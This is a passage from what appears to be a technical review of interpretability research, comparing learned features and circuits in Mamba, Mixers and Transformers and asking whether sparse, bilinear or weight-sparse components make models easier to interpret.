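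Papers from 2026 have not settled on one description of the learned algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the clock and the pizza as two solutions to the same task and cites the proposal to unify them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard Transformer as using the clock. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) traces grokking in small Transformers to a circuit spread over attention and MLPs, with most of the effect passing through the final MLP. It concludes that its results rule out a universal law across architectures.

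### Was the network without attention easier to explain?

Holding attention constant made the network easier to analyse because there were no attention patterns to account for. The rest of the network was simple enough for Yip and colleagues to explain the ReLU layer, which earlier attempts had failed to do. But the algorithm itself became harder to describe. The clock is a textbook identity that works equally well for all pairs, while the pizza needs a correction for halved angles and relies on other circles to compensate when it fails near opposite points. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, ordinary Transformers have most of these complications too, and they are simply easier to study in the attention-free network.

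None of these studies reverse-engineered a Mixer. Constant attention gives both tokens the same weight, while a Mixer learns its weights and could keep opposite pairs apart. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 no longer land on the same point. We don't know whether training would find such a solution or whether it would be easier to interpret, but testing this would take little compute.

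Modular addition is also unusually easy to analyse in this way. Researchers can run a network on all 3,481 possible inputs, and the symmetry of the task suggests in advance looking for waves. Other operations can be much harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some have no known formula to compare a network with. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, which looked disordered until researchers found the right coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that a Transformer's solution becomes readable once each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power of a fixed base that equals the number. This turns multiplication into addition, though a researcher has to know to look for it. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, the numbers 2 and 6 are $3^2$ and $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which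 is 5.

The task also doesn't require the model to search its input for the numbers to add, which is the kind of work attention does best. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer on sums in which variables can stand for numbers, so the model first has to find their values. Attention located the numbers, and the second layer's value and output weights, together with its MLP, added them. A network without attention can evidently do the addition, but fixed mixing has so far done worst at the kind of search needed to find the numbers.

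## Do recurrent attention-free models learn the same features as Transformers?

Recurrent models such as Mamba are the attention-free models on which researchers have tried most of the tools developed for Transformers. Some have about the same size and training text as a Transformer, so researchers can compare what the two learn from ordinary language as well as from artificial tasks such as modular addition.

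Published results seem to contradict each other. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) found that a Transformer's features match Mamba's almost as well as they match those of a second Transformer. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) reported a close counterpart for 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta et al., 2026) reported that only 5 per cent of features transfer between the architectures. Of the three results, the one in *Towards Universality* has by far the best support.

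### How Mamba carries information forward

For a single number $h$ in Mamba's hidden state, the update and the output are

$$h_t = e^{a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $a$ is a learned negative number. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the content at position $t$. If $a\Delta_t$ is −0.1, the state keeps about 90 per cent of its old value, and if it is −2.3, the state keeps about 10 per cent. Position $t$ therefore reads from an earlier position $s$ with the weight $C_t\,e^{a(\Delta_{s+1}+\dots+\Delta_t)}\,\Delta_s B_s$. ResMLP has one trained number in place of this expression, while Mamba's weight depends on both tokens and on every token between them, since each of those can erase part of the state. Mamba also has a component with fixed mixing, a short convolution that combines each token with the three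 before it, before the state update.

### Matching features by their activity

Wang and colleagues compared a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and Pythia-160M, a Transformer. The difference in size comes almost entirely from Pythia's separate matrix for output tokens. Both models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same collection of text, the Pile. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of each model, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they looked for the Mamba feature with the most similar activity:

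$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big),$$

where $v$ lists a feature's activity on every token.

The average of $\rho_i$ between Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. For comparison, repeating the search with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed gave 0.76, and repeating it with a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. So most of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the autoencoders, which don't find quite the same features twice even in one network. Retraining the Transformer lowers the score by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

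Many of the best matches are not very informative. Features with a correlation close to 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and any language model probably has those. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Features below 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning. Simple features also match easily between two Transformers, so the comparison with the second Pythia is useful here too. More than 60 per cent of Pythia's features had nearly the same score in both comparisons.

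The test slightly favours Mamba, though. It has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each search had 589,824 candidates instead of 294,912, and the best match from a larger pool tends to score higher. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the matches also followed the order of the layers. A feature in Pythia's layer 4, for example, usually had its best match around Mamba's layer 8, which would be unlikely if most of the matches were accidental.

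Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an RWKV model of 169 million parameters and got similar but slightly lower scores. They caution that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, so rare features could still differ between architectures.

### What 99.98 per cent means

Nagaraj and colleagues used a different score. They recorded only whether a feature was active on each of 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and ignored how strongly. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which two features are active, their Jaccard similarity is

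$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its best match in Pythia had a $J$ above 0.35, and 12,285 of 12,288 features did. But the highest score in the study was only 0.41. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens and share 58 of them would score about 0.41. So even for the best pair, more than half of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one of them.

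Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they acknowledge that they had no random baseline. Without one, a score of 0.35 is hard to interpret, because the score expected by chance depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features would score about 0.005 by chance if each were active on 1 per cent of tokens, but 0.33 if each were active on half of them. The paper doesn't give these rates. Nearly all the scores lie between 0.35 and 0.41, which is suspicious because one would expect some features to match much better than others, as they did for Wang and colleagues. The range could be this narrow because most features are active on a large share of tokens.

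Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used randomly paired features as a baseline in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared only Transformers, and checked whether matched features had more similar geometry than the random pairs. For a score that takes the best of many candidates, one could shift one model's activity by a few hundred tokens relative to the other's and repeat the whole search. Any matches that remained would be due to chance.

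Nagaraj and colleagues also used less comparable models than Wang and colleagues did. Their Transformer, Pythia-70M, has about half as many parameters as their Mamba, and they examined only one layer near the middle of each model. Pythia's autoencoder had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288.

This difference matters for Nagaraj and colleagues' claim that Mamba's limited state makes it combine unrelated formatting details in one feature. Their example is a Mamba feature that responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. But an autoencoder with fewer features may have to combine things that a larger one can separate. The researchers accept that this could be part of the explanation and present the example as a hypothesis.

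### The 5 per cent result

Sunku Mohan and colleagues compared the same size of Mamba with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter Transformer trained on different text. They report an "activation similarity" of 0.78, a "functional similarity" of 0.23 and 5 per cent transferable features. The paragraph with these figures doesn't define the measures or give a baseline, such as the functional similarity between two Transformers.

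The 0.78 is close to Wang and colleagues' average, although the two numbers may measure different things. If "functional" means a feature's effect on the output, the results need not contradict each other. Two features can be active on the same tokens while later layers use them differently. For example, both models could have a feature for first names, but only one might use it to predict a surname. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Nagaraj and colleagues tested how their matched features affect the output.

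The low figures could also come from the method. Sunku Mohan and colleagues describe an autoencoder that compresses 768 dimensions into 230, whereas Wang and colleagues expanded 768 into 24,576. A compressed code has to put more information into each unit, so its units may be harder to match between models.

In another experiment with a similar problem, they removed the parts of each model's activity that they associated with factual knowledge, then tested the model on nine kinds of fact, such as capitals and record labels. Mamba's perplexity rose on all nine, by between 46 and 475 per cent, while GPT-2's fell on seven. They conclude that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in fewer places. But lower perplexity means that GPT-2's predictions improved, so the removed activity probably wasn't where it stored those facts, and the procedure may have worked less well on GPT-2.

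| | Wang and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues | Sunku Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compared with Mamba-130M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small, 124M |
| Training text | Same | Same apart from removed duplicates | Different |
| What the score measures | Correlation of activity | Overlap of active tokens | Not defined |
| Baseline | Second Pythia: 0.76 | None | None |
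| Main result | 0.74 on average | 99.98% above 0.35 | 0.23; 5% transferable |

### Induction in Mamba

Two models can have similar features but different circuits, so Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit, which continues A B C … A with B. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which replacement activations affect the output only along chosen connections. They took the replacement activations from a run in which a different token followed the first A.

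They first replaced the hidden state just before the second A, one layer at a time. In layer 17, this lowered the score of the correct answer by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing the state in any other layer never lowered the score by much more than 2 points. Next, they replaced the inputs to layer 17's state at different positions. Replacing the inputs at C, the token after the pair, lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. Replacing them at A or B made almost no difference.

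Information about A and B gets to C through the short convolution. When Wang and colleagues replaced the convolution's input from either A or B, the score fell by at least 8 points. The convolution apparently gathers both tokens at C, and the layer then writes them into the state together. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B.

Mamba's convolution thus plays the same role as the first head in a Transformer's induction circuit, and its state plays the same role as the second. The main difference is that Mamba stores the pair one token later. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but they saw the same delay in an early test on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary".

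These interventions are stronger evidence than matching features because they show that the model needs this information at these places. But they don't show that the circuit is sufficient, and Wang and colleagues compared it with the Transformer's circuit only qualitatively.

### Which tools need changing

Tools that work on a layer's output vectors transfer most easily. A recurrent model adds its layers' outputs to a residual stream just as a Transformer does, so Wang and colleagues could train ordinary sparse autoencoders on it. They could also use path patching once they had decided which states and inputs to replace. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied two more such tools to Mamba. The tuned lens translates a middle layer's activity into a prediction of the next token. Contrastive activation addition steers a model by adding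 the difference between its activity on two contrasting sets of prompts.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues steered Mamba by multiplying selected activity in layer 20 by two or five. They report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven recurrent and related models. But in one of their control experiments, the same kind of steering did not change Mamba's accuracy on an instruction-following test, which stayed at 72.5 per cent.

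Attention maps need more adaptation. Ali and colleagues calculated a table of weights between positions from Mamba's state equations, but the weights in each row don't sum to one as softmax weights do.

The hidden state itself needs different tools. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studied Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen 3.5. Its state is a matrix $S$, which each token updates by

$$\tilde S = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S - \beta_t k_t\,\big(\tilde S^{\top} k_t\big)^{\top} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

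The factor $\alpha_t$ makes old information fade, which leaves $\tilde S$. The subtracted term removes some of what $\tilde S$ holds under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$ under that key. An ordinary autoencoder's features are vectors, so they can't replace this matrix. Flattening the state into a vector of 16,384 numbers would get around this, but a single feature might then combine several writes. Young instead trained an autoencoder whose features have the same form as a write, $p_i r_i^{\top}$, which takes only 256 numbers per feature.

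To test these features, Young replaced the model's own write at a position with the most active feature and measured how much the final prediction changed. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, replacing the write changed the prediction less than deleting it did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. In layer 9, the median change was 0.40 with the feature, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random feature. The features were poorer substitutes in the other two layers; in layer 1, the median change was 2.07 with the feature and 2.82 with deletion.

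The form of these features also makes it possible to estimate how a small addition to the state affects the score of a particular word:

$$\text{change in score} \approx G\,(r_i \cdot q)\,(p_i \cdot u).$$

Here $G$ is the fraction of the addition that has not yet faded, $q$ is the query that reads the state, and $u$ is the word's vector in the output matrix. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, this formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the measured changes for a typical one of the eight features tested. A researcher can therefore use it to trace stored information from the state to a word.

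These results have not carried over well to other models. The formula failed on Mamba-2 and on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The features beat deletion at 88 per cent of positions in Mamba-2, but were near chance in RWKV-7 and the larger Qwen. On the smaller Qwen, an autoencoder trained on the flattened state did as well as the new one once Young reduced its features to the form of a single write. When Young retrained the new autoencoder from another seed, fewer than 1 per cent of its features reappeared, so it is risky to attach much meaning to any one of them.

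### What carries over to fixed mixing

All four of these studies of recurrent models concern language models, and none includes a Mixer. They suggest that a model's features depend more on its training data than on how it mixes tokens. The RWKV comparison is the most relevant to fixed mixing, because the RWKV model that Arora and colleagues tested is a gated convolution with fixed filters. If both studies used the same version of RWKV, a model with fixed filters can share many features with a Transformer. However, Mixer has a different kind of gate, and its weights are tied to positions.

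A Mixer could share most features with a Transformer and still be worse at recall, because the average match can be high even when the features and circuits for recall are missing.

In Mamba's induction circuit, fixed mixing gathers the neighbouring tokens, but the retrieval step uses the input-dependent state. The circuit is therefore no reason to expect a compact induction mechanism in a Mixer.

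The tools should be easier to transfer than the findings. A Mixer has a residual stream and no recurrent state, so researchers could use sparse autoencoders and activation patching without the changes that Young needed. A first test could compare Mixer-B/16 with ViT-B/16, which divide an image into the same patches, and use a second ViT as the baseline. But Badger found that a mixer's token often describes parts of the image outside its own patch. Matching features patch by patch could miss some that the two models share, so it would be worth also matching them by their activity over whole images.

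## Do simpler components make a model easier to interpret at equal size?

Two networks can share most of their features and still differ in how hard they are to understand. To compare them, researchers need a measure that applies to both. The usual candidates are how well single neurons can be explained, the sparsity that a sparse autoencoder can reach, and circuit size. These measures can rank the networks differently, and a network can score better on any of them simply because it does less.

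### Ways of measuring interpretability

A good explanation of a neuron lets someone predict when the neuron will be active on new inputs. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests this automatically with the AutoInterp score. A language model reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes a description. Using only that description, it then predicts which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Half of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. A high score doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for anything. The test can also miss a second meaning that appears only when the neuron is weakly active, because it relies mostly on strong activity.

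For a sparse autoencoder, the question is how few features it needs to reconstruct a network's activity. If $h$ is an activation vector, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the fraction of variance left unexplained is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

Allowing more active features lowers this unexplained fraction. If one network needs 20 active features per token to reach 0.15 and another needs 80, the first is easier to decompose, but it may need fewer features because it represents less. The unexplained part can also have a large effect on the output even when it is small. In addition, a few channels with very large values can account for most of the variance.

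Circuit size only means something at a fixed level of faithfulness. Korznikov and colleagues define faithfulness $F$ and completeness $C$ by the probability of the word that the model predicts:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the word's probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is its probability with the circuit's neurons set to zero. A perfect circuit has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$. To reach a faithfulness of 0.95, a circuit needs to give the word a probability of 0.93 if the full model gives it 0.98, but only 0.475 if a weaker full model gives it 0.50.

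Counting components is also a misleading way to compare the simplicity of circuits across architectures. An attention head in ViT-B/16 has 196,608 weights, while a token-mixing unit in Mixer-B/16 has 392, so ten heads and ten token-mixing units do not make equally simple circuits.

### How the measures can disagree

Three invented models decide whether a sentence should end with a question mark. Model A has 12 relevant neurons, each of which responds to one opening word, such as "who" or "where". Model B has one neuron that responds to every kind of question but also to recipes. Model C has one neuron that responds to "who" and misses all other questions.

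| Invented model | Questions punctuated correctly | Average neuron score | Neurons in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.95 | 12 |
| B | 95% | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0.95 | 1 |

Models A and B perform equally well, but A's neurons are easier to interpret and B's circuit is smaller. Model C does best on both measures, but only because it has learned so little. Faithfulness doesn't correct for this, because it measures how closely a circuit reproduces its own model's behavior, however little that model has learned.

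Comparing models with equal loss avoids favoring a weak model. But models with equal loss often differ in size, so an experiment should ideally report comparisons at both equal loss and equal size.

### Letting only a few neurons be active

Elhage and colleagues, in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), changed only the activation function of a Transformer's MLPs. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

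$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The SoLU activation function turns (3, 1, 0, 0) into about (2.43, 0.11, 0, 0). It preserves most of the strongest neuron's value while suppressing most of the weaker one's, which favours giving each feature its own neuron. In blind tests, people readily found an explanation for 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary ones. SoLU adds almost no parameters and hardly affected performance, so the models compared were close in both size and loss.

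But Elhage and colleagues had to add a LayerNorm after SoLU to avoid a loss of performance, and this can make features hard to detect in the neurons before it. For example, SoLU shrinks a feature spread over two neurons from (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and LayerNorm turns that into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature three times as strong, (3, 3, 0, 0), becomes about (1.43, 1.43, 0, 0) after SoLU and the same (1, 1, −1, −1) after LayerNorm. The spread-out feature therefore looks weak before LayerNorm, but later layers receive it at full strength. The rise to 60 per cent is in the share of neurons that have an explanation, which can differ from the share of the computation that people can explain.

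Korznikov and colleagues enforce sparsity directly. Their MLP keeps the $K$ most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}h)\big).$$

Their main model has five layers with 256 channels and 8,192 neurons each, at most eight of which are active on any token. They trained it on TinyStories and compared it with dense models, which have no limit on active neurons.

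| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model has about 21 million MLP weights, while the dense model with the same loss has 2.6 million. A dense model of equal width has the same number of parameters as the sparse model but a lower loss. The sparse model scores higher on interpretability than either dense model, so neither its larger size nor its weaker performance is likely to explain the whole gain. Widening the dense model accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, though that difference is within the margin of error. The limit on active neurons accounts for the rest.

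The sparse model's circuits are small too. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reach a faithfulness of 0.95 for the word "eat". Some respond to single words of the prompt, one responds to a character's hunger, and others promote verbs. Setting all 11 to zero still leaves "eat" with a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons can also support the prediction. Korznikov and colleagues tried 15 more prompts, and 14 reached the same faithfulness within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. The design helps keep circuits small because at most 40 neurons in the whole network can be active on any one token.

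Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required making the MLP only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The models were all tiny and trained on simple stories, so the increase in width could be quite different for a large language model.

### Bilinear MLPs

Pearce and colleagues took a different approach and removed the elementwise nonlinearity. A bilinear MLP applies two matrices to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

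$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

To find out what the layer contributes to some output direction $u$, such as the direction that promotes a particular answer, one can collect all the weights into a single symmetric matrix:

$$u^{\top}g(x) = x^{\top}Q_u\,x, \qquad Q_u = \tfrac12\sum_k u_k\big(w_kv_k^{\top} + v_kw_k^{\top}\big).$$

Here $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the $k$-th rows of $W$ and $V$, written as columns. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

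$$u^{\top}g(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i^{\top}x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. The layer measures how strongly the pattern is present, squares the result, and adds it to or subtracts it from the output, depending on the sign of $\lambda_i$. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the others, a researcher can describe most of the layer's behavior with a few patterns, without running the network on any data. ReLU and GELU layers have no such exact formula.

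Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when a text contains "not", $x_2$ is 1 when it contains "good", and the layer should detect the two together by computing $x_1x_2$. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1x_2 = \frac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \frac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

The description is exact, but a person would choose a different one. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so the method finds a sum and a difference where "both words are present" would be clearer.

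In image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors accounted for most of the classifiers' performance and that many resembled parts of digits. They used these eigenvectors to construct images that the network misclassifies. In a small language model, they used sparse autoencoders to identify features in the layer's inputs and outputs, and found a circuit in which negation reverses the sentiment of a phrase. Interpreting the language model's weights therefore still required a separate method for finding features.

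Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear MLPs perform about as well as ordinary ones. They support their case for interpretability with worked examples, which show that a new kind of analysis is possible but not how much easier the model is to understand overall. The same approach could work for token mixing. A Mixer with bilinear token-mixing MLPs would have eigenvectors over image positions, which could be drawn as maps. Unlike the existing maps of Mixer-B/16, these would include the effect of the outgoing weights.

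### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing one in four values to be nonzero.

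The researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could reach a target loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average activity. They measured the size of each resulting circuit by counting the non-zero weights connecting its parts. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on its training data.

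The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The four central components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might have been able to trace the circuit without knowing the task. A circuit for counting nested brackets involves far more connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

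Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict an error in the full model. One of the circuit's attention heads averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The head's attention scores are almost constant, so it does fixed mixing. Sparse training produced fixed mixing here, where the task needed only an average, but the string circuit still searches for the opening quotation mark, whose position varies.

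Comparing these models at equal size is awkward because size can mean all weights or only the non-zero ones. Making a model sparser while keeping the total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed shrinks its circuits and lowers its loss. However, a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues couldn't preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

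Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks. On a third task, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori then tested the search method on a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had never learned this task, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 neurons and channels that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for a real pronoun task had about ten neurons and channels.

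Some circuits for real tasks also misrepresented the model. In one, an attention head that normally attended to a person's name attended uniformly instead. The circuit still worked because the remaining channels carried a signal only at the name. The search had replaced input-dependent mixing with fixed mixing, which made the circuit smaller but meant it found the name differently from the model.

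In another test, Drori searched for circuits using sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the right pronoun matches the first person. A circuit can solve these by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the opposite gender. The full model was also right on 81 per cent of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the extracted circuits got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

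Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values, which may give more faithful circuits. They also confirmed that removing a circuit from the full model severely damages performance on the circuit's task. The 16-fold difference is still less certain than it first appeared, because nobody has repeated the comparison with a search that reliably finds faithful circuits.

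Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify where the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the program applied. For example, if setting a weight to zero raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it on the tokens "import" and "from" removes 0.0009 of that increase, the program recovers 90 per cent of the effect. They required the program to recover at least 75 per cent of the effect on new text, and restoring the weight everywhere else to recover at most 25 per cent.

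By this test, 15 per cent of the non-zero MLP weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable description. In Drori's sparse model the figure was 9.6 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture and training text. This is evidence that sparsity makes a model easier to interpret, and it doesn't rely on Drori's or OpenAI's circuit search. But most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description, and the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

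### Human studies of vision models

None of these experiments removed attention. Studies of vision models are closer to a comparison of Mixers and Transformers because they include networks with and without attention. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest of these with human participants, with over 130,000 responses on 767 units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images activated it more.

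The study covered nine models, including two Vision Transformers and convolutional networks ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million), but no Mixer. With natural images as examples, participants answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest networks, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored lower than GoogLeNet. The 80 per cent figure overstates how interpretable all the models are, because the test used the images with the most extreme activity, and scores fell sharply when the choices were harder.

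This is weak evidence against attention. ConvNeXt-B has no attention and about as many parameters as ViT-B, yet it also scored below GoogLeNet. In the Vision Transformers, Zimmermann and colleagues tested only units in the MLPs that process each patch separately. Mixers have the same kind of MLP, so the study gives no reason to expect a Mixer's units to be easier to interpret.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes Vision Transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, but it cites earlier work for this rather than testing it. The differences in the human study were also small, so the claim about architecture is plausible but poorly supported.

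In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images are. The program's average scores for the nine original models correlated at 0.98 with the participants' scores. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. The Brendel Group's companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, adds that linear and convolutional layers mostly score higher than normalisation layers. A model's average therefore depends partly on which layers the researchers include.

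Almost all of the 835 models came from timm, Ross Wightman's library, which also offers Mixers. Scoring Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 this way would be an easy first test because it needs no participants. The two models should have the same training data and objective, because training affects the result even when the architecture stays the same. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked 377 people about autoencoder features from six Vision Transformers. Participants found features from four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv2, harder to locate in images and to describe than features from ordinary classifiers of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark in that study, so better models need not be harder to interpret.

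### Can tools applied after training do the same job?

Changing the architecture would be unnecessary if researchers could explain ordinary models well enough with tools they apply afterwards. One such tool is the transcoder, which imitates an MLP with a wider and sparser one:

$$T(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so its weights also suggest which inputs produce each feature. Training one takes far less compute than training a weight-sparse model of similar ability, and it doesn't change the original model's performance. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao treats the need to train a new model as a downside of weight sparsity, which he accepts because weight sparsity makes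 the circuits so clean.

These tools can make a large difference. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated autoencoder features as clearer than neurons in every layer of a Vision Transformer. Circuits of features had an average faithfulness of 94 per cent across different sizes, compared with 61 per cent for circuits of neurons. But to keep the circuits small, the method averages features over all patches and avoids analysing attention, so it reveals little about token mixing, which is where Vision Transformers and Mixers differ.

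Ordinary neurons may also be more useful for interpretability than their reputation suggests. Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as autoencoder features. If so, finding small circuits doesn't require a new architecture or a replacement for the MLP. But a neuron in a small circuit can still be hard to label, like the invented neuron for questions and recipes.

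Researchers normally can't check whether a transcoder finds the features a model uses, but Korznikov and colleagues could because their sparse model has known neurons, most of which are easy to describe. They trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. They then compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction each tool found. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 means the same direction and random directions would give about 0.2.

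Transcoders do better on this test, but a cosine of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalised error of only 1 per cent. A tool can therefore reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly using features that differ considerably from the layer's own. In a real model, where the true features are unknown, researchers could mistake the low error for evidence that the tool had found them.

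Transcoder features, like autoencoder features, can change when a text is reworded. When Ladner and Althoff rephrased whole sentences, the average overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after ranged from 0.31 to 0.54 across the four models they tested with transcoders. Transcoders also generally reproduced the computation they replace less accurately than autoencoders did, which is unsurprising because their task is harder. Special training reduced the guaranteed maximum error of a GPT-2 autoencoder by about 90 per cent, but Ladner and Althoff could still guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain in the top 20 after a change of wording.

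The two approaches can also work together. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one and used small networks called bridges to translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect, and they regard both results as preliminary.

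### Where the gains came from

Simpler components can mean fewer kinds of parts, sparser parts, or parts that are closer to linear. Almost all of the measured gains in interpretability came from sparsity. SoLU models, Korznikov and colleagues' model and weight-sparse Transformers all keep both attention and MLPs, but they have fewer active neurons or fewer connections per neuron.

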